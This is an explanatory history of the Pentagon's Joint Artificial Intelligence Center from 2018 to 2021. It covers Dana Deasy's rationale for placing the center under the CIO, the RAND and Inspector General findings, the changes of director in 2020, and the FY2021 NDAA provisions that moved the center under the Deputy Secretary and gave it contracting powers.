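# Dana Deasy and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: leadership changes, the move to the Deputy Secretary and the merger into the CDAO

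## The JAIC under the Chief Information Officer, 2018 to 2020

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was a United States Department of Defense office set up in June 2018 to spread the use of artificial intelligence (AI) across the armed services and the department's many agencies. In 2022 the department merged it into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). For its first two and a half years, the center was under the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), the official responsible for networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Dana Deasy held that post from May 2018 to January 2021. Congress then removed the center from the CIO's control, and a central question about its short history is whether the old arrangement had held it back.

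Before joining the Pentagon, Deasy was global CIO of JPMorgan Chase, where he had a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 technologists. He had earlier held similar posts at BP, General Motors North America, Tyco and Siemens Americas. The JAIC's director reported to him, and he reported to the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary, the second-ranking civilian, who runs the department's daily management and settles budget disputes. As CIO, Deasy was a Principal Staff Assistant, a senior official who answers directly to those two and can issue policy in a given area. The JAIC's director did not have that status, so a dispute between the center and one of the armed services ordinarily went through Deasy before it reached anyone who could settle it.

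A Deputy Secretary can create such a chain of command by memo, as one did for the JAIC, and a successor can replace the memo. Congress can also set reporting lines in law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defense policy law, which binds the Pentagon until Congress amends it.

### The founding

The idea for the center came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leadership. In October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*, the board proposed "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning. The Pentagon instead gave the new center the job of getting existing technology into use and left research with the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E)), the department's chief technology officer.

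Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the center's founding memo on 27 June 2018. (Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who became its first director around the end of that year, is no relation.) The law firm Covington (2018), which summarized the memo for contractors, listed three goals: to deliver AI tools faster, to widen their effect across the department, and to synchronize existing work. MeriTalk put the number of existing AI projects at roughly 600. ExecutiveGov reported that Deasy had a month to draw up a preliminary list of projects for the center, so that work could begin by 27 September. The center would also take over Project Maven, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI effort, used machine learning to help analysts search drone video. The Pentagon estimated that the center would cost $1.7 billion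 over six years, Futurism reported.

Seven weeks later, on 13 August 2018, the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 became law. Section 238 directed the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work, define the term "artificial intelligence", and name one senior official with principal responsibility for the coordination. That official was to write a strategic plan and complete a study of the field. Congress left the choice of official to the Secretary, and Deputy Secretary David Norquist did not designate the JAIC's director until October 2019. Even then, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* reported, the director could offer the services guidance on their AI spending but could not direct it.

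The memo's main coordination tool was a requirement that services and agencies coordinate with the JAIC on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. For less expensive initiatives, it only encouraged them to collaborate. The director was to keep an account of the department's AI initiatives, and the Pentagon would review the $15 million threshold annually. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described the result as oversight of almost all AI efforts in the services and defense agencies.

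That reading was too generous, for two reasons. First, most projects must have fallen below the $15 million threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investment at $927 million for fiscal year 2020 and counted more than 600 active projects, an average of about $1.5 million each. That figure omits classified work, and a few programs, such as Maven, were much larger than the average. Second, coordinating the larger projects did not mean controlling how the services ran or funded them, as Deasy explained in his written testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2018, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*. He said the JAIC would ensure that projects began to use common tools, manage data well and test rigorously, and would take on a greater role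 "over time, when properly resourced".

The JAIC also led projects of its own, called National Mission Initiatives, on problems that cut across the services. (Component Mission Initiatives belonged to a single service or agency, with the JAIC helping.) The first two were deliberately modest. One used maintenance data to predict failures in H-60 helicopters, chosen because enough data existed to train the algorithms and the return would be easy to measure. The other applied tools from Project Maven to wildfires and hurricanes. A third, on detecting intruders in military networks, was planned for fiscal year 2020. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) records a March 2019 hearing at which General Shanahan explained that the center needed early successes to show what was possible. He then had 30 people, on loan from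 elsewhere in the department, and would get no permanent staff until the next fiscal year.

### Deasy's case for the CIO

Nobody in Congress seems to have objected to placing the center under the CIO in 2018, but at least one member wanted the choice explained. At the House hearing of 11 December, Representative James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how a center under the CIO would bring the department's efforts together and how it fitted with the Pentagon's plans for cloud computing. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), contains the fullest statement of Deasy's reasoning. He based his argument on the infrastructure that AI needs and never compared his office with other places the center could have gone.

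Deasy told the subcommittee that the department needed a shared cloud before it could expand its use of AI. He said AI had become so prominent because computing power and storage were now practically unlimited, and the military could have both on demand only through a cloud shared by the whole department. The data and the algorithms would sit on top of it. Troops at the edge of a battlefield, with poor connections, would need cloud services too, so he did not mean one central warehouse. In his written statement he called the cloud and AI programs "mutually reinforcing, mutually dependent undertakings".

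Deasy expected the JAIC's first problems to be with data. He predicted that its early projects would repeatedly face the same questions: which source was authoritative, what format the data was in, and whether there were duplicates. The center would learn from each project what standards to set for images, audio or text, and everyone could then use those standards. This thinking was behind the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's planned platform of shared data, tools and computing. Deasy also thought AI could improve network security by spotting the change in normal traffic when an intruder moves sideways through a network and tries to take data out, so the CIO's office would be the JAIC's customer as well as its supplier.

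This is a persuasive argument for building a shared platform under the CIO, but two of its supports were weaker than they looked. Deasy was still campaigning for the department-wide cloud, and the Pentagon's new Chief Data Officer worked for the Chief Management Officer, a separate official with whom Deasy had to form a partnership. When Langevin pressed him on how the department would make sure it owned the data it collected, Deasy replied that it was too early to say and that the center would work out the rules case by case.

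A good platform makes it easier for the Army to build AI in a common way, but it gives nobody the power to stop the Army from building it differently. Deasy seems to have expected the services to come to the JAIC because its tools would save them work. Soon after the center was founded, he had also used an intelligence-technology conference to urge government, companies and universities to support it, according to ExecutiveGov.

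### What RAND found

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, carried out the first outside assessment of the arrangement. General Shanahan commissioned it in December 2018 to meet the spirit of section 238, which required a study. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, examined how well placed the department was to build or buy, test, field and sustain AI on a large scale. They interviewed 59 people or groups in the Pentagon, 9 elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and 9 in universities. They also conducted six historical case studies and a review of the Pentagon's AI budget, which is not public.

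They judged the department on six dimensions:

- organization, meaning strategy, structure, money and who has authority over what
- advancement, meaning research, prototypes and testing
- adoption, meaning buying, fielding and maintaining the technology
- innovation, both the internal culture and the means of bringing in outside ideas
- data, including the rules and equipment for using it
- talent, meaning how the department recruits, keeps and promotes people with AI skills

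The assessment rated the Pentagon "significantly challenged" on all six. Data was often missing, or one system could not read another's. Testing methods came nowhere near guaranteeing the safety of AI where lives depended on it. The department had no clear way to track its AI specialists. A later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), gave rough estimates of the time needed to reach large-scale use, counted from 2019: up to five years for office applications such as health records, five to ten for most systems that support missions, such as Maven, and more than ten for most AI in weapons. Reorganizing the JAIC could not have done much to shorten the timeline for AI in weapons.

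Tarraf and colleagues were more critical of the JAIC's organization. They wrote that the Pentagon had failed to give the center "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments", which made it "exceedingly difficult" for the JAIC to do its job. It lacked visibility in the sense that people inside and outside the department did not know what it was for. Some interviewees thought of it as a library of good practice, others thought of it as a specialist center for a few tasks such as testing standards, and others wanted it to become an agency. Tarraf and colleagues thought this confusion arose because the Pentagon itself had not decided on the JAIC's role, rather than because of poor publicity. They were less concerned about the size of the JAIC's budget than about how far ahead it was committed. Companies that had changed themselves through AI had committed money for years ahead, but Tarraf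 and colleagues could not establish whether the JAIC was even able to submit its own requests to the Pentagon's multi-year budget process.

The JAIC had neither directive authority, the power to order other parts of the department to act, nor budget authority, the power to steer or stop their spending. Suppose the Navy started a $20 million project that duplicated one in the Army. The Navy would have to coordinate with the JAIC, as the memo required, and the JAIC would record the project and might well notice the overlap. It could recommend that the two services share their work, but if the Navy declined, the JAIC could neither halt the project nor move the money. Tarraf and colleagues observed that the center could catalogue AI activities but that it was unclear how a catalogue would help spread AI. They also doubted that the catalogue could be complete, since nobody had settled who decides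 what counts as an AI project. Deasy had run into the same difficulty at the House hearing, where he said that some of the department's supposed AI programs were closer to business analytics.

The JAIC paid for the RAND study that found it needed more power, which is a reason to treat the finding with caution. Breaking Defense raised this point when the report came out, adding that RAND, despite its reputation for independence, seldom challenges the premises of the Pentagon's questions. RAND openly took it as given that the department should adopt AI on a large scale, and acknowledged that its choice of interviewees depended partly on who was available. Still, most of the government interviews were with people outside the JAIC, in the services, the research agencies and other Pentagon offices. The report also criticizes the JAIC for having no five-year plan and no precise objective on which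 to base one, and it records only patchy support for the National Mission Initiatives. The planned common platform had more support, which is some evidence for Deasy's side of the argument.

Tarraf and colleagues offered two remedies. The first would give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce. This followed most directly from their diagnosis, but they doubted it suited the Pentagon. It would probably need an act of Congress, and Congress had recently shifted power away from the center. A reform that took effect in February 2018 had split up the powerful office of the under secretary for acquisition, deliberately weakened the central staff's power to direct the services, and returned much of the authority over purchasing to them. Tarraf and colleagues also questioned their own comparison with industry. The lesson that a central office must drive the change came largely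 from companies, whereas the Pentagon, with its historically independent services, resembles a conglomerate.

The second remedy worked within existing law. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would build up a central AI office with real authority. If the director could not persuade the services, he would take the case to the Deputy Secretary, who had undisputed power to direct them. The plan's weakness was its reliance on the service offices. A brigadier general ran the Army's AI task force and a rear admiral the Navy's, but a captain, a fairly junior officer, jointly led the Air Force's team, and it was unclear what authority any of them had. Tarraf and colleagues also allowed for a still more modest option, in which the JAIC would work only on policy, standards and good practice, but they expected it to bring slower progress.

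Neither remedy involved taking the JAIC away from the CIO. The report attributes the center's difficulties to missing powers, an unclear purpose and uncertain money, and a center with the same powers would have had the same trouble with the hypothetical Navy project whichever office it reported to. The report says little about the CIO's position. Some interviewees wanted the JAIC to report directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, but the report presents this as one opinion among several. Under either remedy, it recommends that the director appear at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group, where the Deputy Secretary and the service chiefs work out questions of resources. Principal Staff Assistants such as Deasy had a standing invitation to the group. The recommendation suggests that having a layer of management between the JAIC and the Deputy Secretary was a disadvantage,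 though a small one that an invitation could fix. The study did not compare the CIO's office with any other home for the JAIC, and it left other models of governance to further research.

According to Breaking Defense, Deasy called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique" and said the department would weigh it alongside advice from the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The NSCAI, an advisory body created by Congress, would soon call for elevating the center.

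### The Inspector General's audit

Six months later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), dated 29 June, examined matters more within the JAIC's control. It assessed the department's progress towards rules for governing AI and checked whether its components were protecting their AI data and technology. The auditors had planned to look for gaps in the governance of the AI portfolio, but found when they started that the department had not made enough progress for that.

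The JAIC had missed a March 2020 deadline for a governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). The auditors wanted it to set a standard definition of AI, improve data sharing and find a way to track AI projects accurately. The founding memo had already required the director to keep an account of those projects two years earlier. The auditors were more confident about a standard definition than Tarraf and colleagues, who had doubted that a single one for the whole department would be workable or useful.

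The JAIC's lack of power over the services explains only part of this. The center could not make a reluctant agency report its projects, but it did not need anyone else's budget to write a framework. A small staff with high turnover more likely caused the framework's delay. RAND's interviewers heard in 2019 that the center expected to lose 70 percent of its people, most of them officers on loan for six months.

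The security findings bear more directly on Deasy's case, because security was one of the reasons for putting AI near the CIO. ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG* reported that four components of the department and two contractors had failed to apply security controls consistently. The DoD Office of Inspector General told the CIOs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps to plan for monitoring their networks for unusual activity and for securing data centers, server racks and the keys to them. The lapses occurred at sites that managed AI projects, and the recommendations went to the services' own CIOs, so the audit does not establish that Deasy's office was negligent. But after two years with the JAIC under the Pentagon's chief of cybersecurity, some of the department's AI work still lacked basic protection.

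The JAIC had taken some steps towards governance standards by March 2020 and still intended to publish the framework, but the new date is redacted in the public version of the audit. General Shanahan had left the center by the time the audit appeared, so others took over the work. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General evaluated the AI services and governance of the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, and found that it was also behind schedule.

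## Three directors in 2020: Shanahan, Mulchandani and Groen

Three people led the JAIC, then about two years old, between May and October 2020. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan handed over on 1 June and was due to retire from the Air Force on 1 August, according to Defense Daily. Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, served as acting director until Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over on 1 October, MeriTalk reported. Deasy left on 20 January 2021, the day the presidency changed hands, and his deputy, John Sherman, became acting CIO.

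### Shanahan and the Maven method

Shanahan came to the JAIC from Project Maven and ran it along the same lines. Blank (2020), in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, paraphrased a talk in which Shanahan, by then retired, described the method. Maven's team began with the problem that analysts watched drone video in 12-hour shifts and still could not get through it all. Military laboratories had good research but nothing ready to use, so the team adapted commercial software. It released its first updates within four to five months, asked users what was wrong, and sometimes issued corrections every two weeks. In Afghanistan, for example, the software failed to recognize women in full-length burkas because its training data contained none. The team retrained the software with footage from the field, and it improved.

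Shanahan told an audience in June 2020 that two years earlier the JAIC had consisted of four volunteers with no money and a couple of cubicles, C4ISRNET (2020) reported. He said he was leaving behind 185 people and a $1.3 billion budget. The budget must cover several years, because the annual sums were much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists $89 million for fiscal year 2019, $242.5 million for 2020 and $278.2 million for 2021. The 185 people probably included contractors, because *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of JAIC slides from May 2020, lists a government staff of 75 (59 civilians and 16 military), with growth to 158 planned for fiscal year 2021.

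Shanahan saw the JAIC's purpose as getting working tools to troops quickly. He began with helicopter maintenance and disaster relief, where mistakes would do less harm. FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war* reported that on his last day at the Pentagon he said the center was ready for warfare, by which he meant projects such as faster communications, not "killer robots". That May the JAIC had given the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year task order worth up to $800 million, much of it for such projects.

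As he left, he said that the "foundational elements" were in place and that the JAIC now had one to two years to deliver. This was a fair description of a center that had grown quickly but finished little. The May slides show that 25 leads for its health projects had turned into seven funded products, two of which were ready as prototypes.

By October Shanahan was emphasizing shared tools instead. He told Blank's class that 200 people, including contractors, were unlikely to change how the whole department used AI. He said the JAIC had to build things that everyone else could use, above all the Joint Common Foundation, or it would "last for a few years and go away".

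### Mulchandani's four months

Mulchandani had joined the JAIC in June 2019 after more than 25 years in Silicon Valley, most recently as a vice president of the software firm Citrix. Unlike Shanahan, he took over a center that already had money and staff and had finished reorganizing in March. He told VentureBeat (2020) that the JAIC was now the only organization in the Pentagon with product managers, who at software companies work out what customers need and see a product through to release. He told National Defense that the JAIC would get a prototype going and then hand it to a customer to expand.

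At a press briefing on 8 July, Mulchandani, the acting director, made joint warfighting the center's priority. Its work would mainly support Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services so that a commander in one could act on information from another. Strout (2020) reported that Mulchandani described the JAIC's likely flagship project as "cognitive assistance", software to help people cope with too much information, and promised full human control. Shanahan had already named joint warfighting the top priority for 2020, according to Inside Defense, so Mulchandani was continuing his predecessor's plan.

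Mulchandani told reporters in September that AI was "just tech" and that the military had to get good at buying, deploying and running software on a large scale (Department of Defense, *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning*, 2020). This fitted Deasy's view of AI as one part of a larger modernization of computing. Deasy gave a speech the same day listing what the JAIC had achieved under him (Vergun, *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative*, 2020). His best example was a dashboard for US Northern Command, which helped National Guard teams manage supply chains and limit panic buying during a national emergency. The JAIC took it from concept to code in weeks. Deasy was not a neutral judge, and he gave no measure of how much the dashboard had helped. Still, the speed suggests that reporting through the CIO did not slow the JAIC down when a commander wanted its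 help and no military service obstructed the work.

### Groen and "JAIC 2.0"

Groen, an intelligence officer, came from the National Security Agency, where he had been deputy chief of computer network operations. He took over about 30 projects in six areas. In November 2020 he announced "JAIC 2.0", a new phase in which the center would concentrate on helping the rest of the department build or buy AI. FedScoop's *'JAIC 2.0' moves away from building products to focus on DOD-wide AI* described this as a move away from products, but Groen said the JAIC would still make some.

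The name "JAIC 2.0" was in use before Groen became director. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center slides date a realignment of that name to March 2020, when Shanahan was still in charge, and in July Defense Daily's *DoD's Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For 'JAIC 2.0'* used it for Mulchandani's plans. The slides already called for "platforms, not apps" and for every deliverable to be repeatable. Groen went further by making other people's AI projects the main measure of the center's success.

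In practice, this meant sending out what Groen called "flyaway teams". A team would visit an office and ask which decisions it had to make, what data would improve them, and whether the office had that data and could access it. Groen called this "decision engineering" and thought it harder than writing the algorithm. According to Nextgov's *JAIC focuses on warfighting capabilities* (2020), he told reporters that with an unlimited budget the JAIC might build the algorithm itself, but with a limited one, sometimes the best it could do was introduce the office to a suitable contractor. The JAIC was also preparing contracts that other offices could use to buy AI.

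The JAIC's budget helps explain the change. It nearly tripled between fiscal years 2019 and 2020, then grew by only 15 percent in 2021. Deasy gave the 2020 figure as $268 million, but GAO and the JAIC's slides both give about $243 million. The slides list the department's budget as $705 billion, so the JAIC's share was about 0.03 percent. A center of that size could build a few tools for a few customers. If the aim was to spread AI across the whole department, then whoever was director, most of the money and work had to come from elsewhere.

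Groen's slogan was "AI is not IT". He went on to say that AI was no "digital gadget" that people could use once somebody from IT had given them a login. The context suggests he was warning commanders that they could not leave the thinking to a contractor or a technician, rather than complaining about the CIO, to whom he still reported in November 2020. He seems to have been addressing people who thought they could simply buy AI, while Mulchandani was addressing people who found it exotic.

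The JAIC's work on aircraft maintenance shows how far the change went. Under Shanahan, the center set out to predict failures in H-60 helicopters, and by September 2020 it had delivered an engine-health model to maintainers of Black Hawks (the Army's H-60) in a special operations regiment. Under Groen, the same line of work, now called Joint Logistics, turned to aircraft that need much more work than planned during major maintenance. These overruns tie up the depot and keep aircraft out of service. The team trained a model on past maintenance records to predict them, and demonstrated it on 11 February 2021.

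The JAIC was still building AI under JAIC 2.0, but GAO described the Joint Logistics team's wider purpose as enabling others to develop such tools by improving their access to vehicle data and development software. An Army unit that wanted similar predictions for its trucks would previously have had to persuade the JAIC to take on another project. Under Groen's approach, a flyaway team could help the unit find its repair records, and the unit or a contractor could build the model on the JAIC's platform.

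### The Joint Common Foundation

Groen's plan depended on that platform, the Joint Common Foundation, which the JAIC began developing in 2019. In August 2020, while Mulchandani was acting director, the center gave Deloitte Consulting a $106.4 million task order to design and build the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen*. By September the center was moving its own projects onto an early prototype. It opened the platform for unclassified work in March 2021. Anyone with the identity card that the department issues to its troops, civilian employees and eligible contractors could join and build AI with shared tools. Groen particularly wanted to reach offices he called "disadvantaged users", which had no data scientists or computing infrastructure of their own, Defense Daily reported.

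The JAIC had planned to run the Foundation on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), the department-wide cloud that Deasy had been trying to buy (Munoz, 2020). The contract was worth $10 billion over ten years. Protests and lawsuits held it up until after Deasy had left, and the Pentagon canceled it in July 2021. Officials told GAO that the cancellation, other contracting and budget problems, and the pandemic had delayed the Foundation. In November 2021, the Foundation still had no finished roadmap and no date for full operation. The JAIC hoped the Foundation could handle classified data by 2023.

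Deasy had argued in 2018 that the cloud and AI programs depended on each other, and the JEDI delay supports that view. It also weakens his case for putting the JAIC under the CIO, since that case relied on a cloud the CIO's office did not deliver. The delay did limited damage because the center opened the Foundation on Amazon's commercial cloud and added Microsoft's two months later. Moving the JAIC to another part of the Pentagon would not have ended the JEDI lawsuits, and it might have given the center less influence over what replaced the contract.

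### Whether the turnover did harm

None of the departures looks like a sign of trouble. The Pentagon announced in January 2020 that Shanahan would retire that summer after a 36-year career. Mulchandani filled the gap and then went back to being chief technology officer, as planned. Deasy's departure was the kind that happens at every change of administration. By then Congress had voted to make the JAIC's director report to the Deputy Secretary, so Sherman took charge of the networks and cloud services the center used, while the center itself left the CIO's control.

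The slow replacements are harder to defend. The search for Shanahan's successor was under way when his retirement became public, but President Trump did not nominate Groen until mid-September, according to i360Gov. Groen took office about two weeks later, so most of the delay came before the nomination. For four months a temporary civilian head ran the JAIC in a job meant for a three-star officer. The JAIC may have found it harder to press the services as a result, though it had so little power over them that a permanent director could not have done much more. The CIO's job took even longer to fill. Sherman was acting CIO for 11 months, until the Senate confirmed him on 14 December 2021 and he took the oath three days later, according to GovCon Wire's *John Sherman Starts Full-Time CIO Role at Pentagon* (2021).

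Most of the work continued despite the changes of director. The center had six mission initiatives in both July 2020 and June 2021. Development of the Foundation continued under all three directors, and Deasy was CIO during both handovers. Mulchandani provided the most continuity. He had presented joint warfighting as the priority in July 2020, and in early 2021 he explained the shift towards data and development tools, as Munoz reported in *JAIC shifts focus to data management tools, infrastructure*.

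His change of subject also suggests the most likely harm from the turnover, which is that the services became reluctant to rely on the center. RAND had found in 2019 that people in the department did not know what the JAIC was for. Between June and November 2020 they heard that its purpose was to deliver tools, then to support joint warfighting, then to help everyone else, and two different plans carried the label "JAIC 2.0". Each version made sense, and they overlapped a good deal, but the changes gave an Army or Navy office reason to wait and see. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how the services reacted. The evidence for other causes of slow progress is firmer. GAO attributes the Foundation's delays to contracts, budgets and the pandemic, and does not mention changes of director.

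Six months into JAIC 2.0, Groen said the effort needed to move much faster, according to MeriTalk. By November 2021 the center had entered a third phase, which he described as scaling up AI throughout the department. Mulchandani left in March 2022 and William Streilein of MIT Lincoln Laboratory replaced him (Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, *JAIC's Chief Technology Officer Transitions from Nand Mulchandani to Dr. William Streilein*, 2022). Groen retired from the Marine Corps on 19 May. By then the Pentagon was merging the JAIC into the CDAO, and it did not appoint another director.

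## How Congress moved the JAIC to the Deputy Secretary

In March 2020, the NSCAI proposed taking the JAIC away from the CIO, and Congress did so nine months later. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice-chairman. Its proposal included draft legislation that Congress could insert into the next NDAA.

### The commission's reasons

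The NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) advised that the JAIC's director should report to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate that supervision to the Deputy Secretary. The commission had found good AI projects scattered across the department, but doubted that these would change the department as a whole unless senior leaders pushed. It also argued that attention from senior leaders would help a coordinating office win the services' support. According to C4ISRNET, Work told reporters that AI had to compete with everything else in the budget, so the department's leaders needed to be "driving" the investment themselves.

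The commissioners pointed to the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon innovation office, created in 2012. They said its direct line to the Deputy Secretary gave it the visibility and resources to prove itself to the services and Congress. Later reorganizations changed the reporting line, and Congress put the office back under the Deputy Secretary in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. The example supports the commission's case, but it also shows how easily the Pentagon can undo such an arrangement when the law doesn't require it.

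The commission also wanted the JAIC and the CIO to separate their work fully, with the JAIC handling AI applications and the CIO handling the department's wider digital modernization. Deasy had argued in 2018 that the two depended on each other. The commissioners did not answer that argument, and they left one practical tie in place by letting the JAIC keep its financial relationship with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. They gave no example of a project that Deasy had delayed or a dispute that he had failed to take to the Deputy Secretary. They argued from how the Pentagon generally works, which Work, a former Deputy Secretary, was well placed to describe.

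Shanahan was about to retire, and the Pentagon was deciding whether a civilian should succeed him. The commission recommended another three-star officer, who could deal with the services at a senior level inside their own command structure. An officer with operational experience would also understand what troops needed from AI. The commissioners accepted that a civilian might do the job once the center was better established. They asked Congress to write the rank into law. Section 232 of the eventual act did not include it, but Groen held that rank.

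### From the House draft to the law

In June 2020, the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities chose the Deputy Secretary, rather than the Secretary, to oversee the JAIC in *H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* described this as one step up the chain of command. The subcommittee said it wanted to ensure "data access and visibility" for the JAIC. It did not explain how the move would help, but the military services held most of the data the center wanted, and the Deputy Secretary could order them to share it.

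The subcommittee's draft would have made the Deputy Secretary principally responsible for AI in the department. It would also have let him delegate "administrative and ancillary management duties" for the JAIC to the CIO, so Deasy's office might have kept those duties. A board of directors with members from inside and outside the Pentagon would have overseen the center.

Congress was more cautious in the final bill. It let the Secretary choose the responsible official, put a time limit on the new reporting line, and replaced the board of directors with a board of outside advisors. It dropped the clause about handing duties to the CIO. It also required the Secretary to assign AI responsibilities to a list of officials, including two under secretaries, the JAIC's director and at least one person in each military department. The CIO was not on the list, though the Secretary could add others.

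The House passed the bill in December by a veto-proof majority, according to FedScoop's *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes*. The Senate agreed to it by 84 to 13 on 11 December, according to the legislative record of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act*. The JAIC was a tiny part of the bill, which RTInsights' *Many Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Included in the NDAA* put at 4,500 pages. President Trump vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

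AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces section 232 in *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). For two years from the day the act became law, the section required the JAIC's director to report directly to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority," and so not through the CIO or an under secretary. The requirement would continue after that only if the Deputy Secretary decided to keep it at least 30 days before the deadline and told the congressional defense committees. Otherwise it would lapse at the start of 2023, and the Pentagon could again choose whom the director reported to.

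Section 232 also dealt with the subcommittee's concern about data. The Secretary had 180 days, until the end of June 2021, to issue regulations that would let the JAIC's director "discover, access, share, and appropriately reuse" the services' data and AI models. According to GAO, the Deputy Secretary gave the director this authority in a memo of 22 September, in almost the same words as the act. The official responsible for AI, who since 2019 had been the JAIC's director, also had to reach agreements with every service on the use of data and models. Congress removed the phrase "to the degree practicable" from his list of duties, which made those duties harder to avoid, but he still needed each service's consent to reach an agreement.

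Section 233 created the advisory board. Its members, all from universities or the private sector, would meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress each year until 2024. They could study ethics, staffing or the supply of AI hardware, but had no power over the center. Congress was also cautious about the commission's most ambitious idea, a steering committee on emerging technology that could change existing programs and move resources to new ones. The commission wanted the Deputy Secretary to lead it jointly with the military's second-ranking officer and the deputy head of national intelligence. Section 236 allowed, but did not require, the Secretary to create such a committee, and left the intelligence official off the list of required members.

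### The power to sign contracts

Shanahan had complained in May 2020 that the JAIC was moving too slowly because it lacked acquisition authority, the power to sign contracts in its own name. It usually relied on the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, or on the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told C4ISRNET that an office could know what it needed, find a good product and still have no contract to buy it through. Setting one up could take years. Moving the JAIC from the CIO to a higher office would not by itself have allowed it to buy anything.

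The solution came from the House. The Senate's bill had no similar provision, according to the conference note in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, but the Senate accepted the idea with changes to the details. The resulting section 808, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*, required the Secretary to give the JAIC's director the contracting powers of an agency head. The director would have an acquisition executive to supervise purchases and negotiate with the services about taking over what the center bought. The Secretary also had to provide at least ten full-time employees from the department's existing staff.

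The act limited what the JAIC could spend this way on new contracts to $75 million of the money available "in each of" the fiscal years from 2021 to 2025, which allows up to $375 million over the five years. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) also gave the limit as $75 million a year. GAO's paraphrase leaves out the words "each of", which probably explains why it described the limit as a total of $75 million through fiscal year 2025.

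Even if the limit was annual, the authority was modest. The limit applied to new contracts and came to about 27 percent of the JAIC's 2021 budget. Beyond that, the center would still need another agency's help. The acquisition executive also answered to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment on acquisition matters. The authority would expire on 1 October 2025, although work under existing contracts could continue.

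Congress required a plan and then a 30-day wait before the JAIC could use its new authority. The acquisition under secretary granted the authority in a memo of 31 August 2021, according to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. That was eight months after the override, with only one month left in the first of the five fiscal years. The department had until 15 March 2022 to show Congress something it had delivered under the authority, which left little more than six months to buy, test and hand over a product.

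### What the director still could not do

In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues found that the JAIC lacked directive authority and budget authority over the services. The 2021 act did not grant it either authority, and the commission had not asked Congress to do so. The commission wanted its proposed steering committee to have the power to redirect programs and money. Section 232 did not make the JAIC's director a Principal Staff Assistant or address the long-term funding that Tarraf and colleagues thought the center needed.

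Before 2021, a JAIC director who wanted to stop the hypothetical $20 million Navy project that duplicated an Army one would have had to persuade Deasy to raise the matter with the Deputy Secretary. After the move, the director could raise it himself, and the Navy would have to comply if the Deputy Secretary agreed. This was an advantage, particularly if the CIO had other business with the Navy and did not want a quarrel. But the Deputy Secretary could hear only a few such disputes, so the director still had to persuade the services in all the others.

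Groen and Work discussed the change at a Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021, recorded in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Work called it "a very good first step" and said the department should now create the steering committee. He wanted leaders who would set a direction, reward the parts of the department that followed it and penalize those that did not. The new reporting line let the Deputy Secretary do this but did not require it. Work also proposed a fund to help small AI companies, under the USD(R&E) instead of the JAIC.

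Groen said the change gave the Deputy Secretary and other leaders the means to reinforce their priorities and connect the department's systems. He spoke more about what the JAIC could do for them than about any new power of his own. When a reporter asked which of the commission's proposals the Pentagon would adopt, he said he could not think of any he disagreed with, and that work had begun on about half of those that concerned the military. On priorities, he said that people working on AI "can advocate" but that the department would decide. Several services had their own platforms for developing AI, and Groen hoped to coordinate an alliance to link them, but he did not suggest that he could order them to join.

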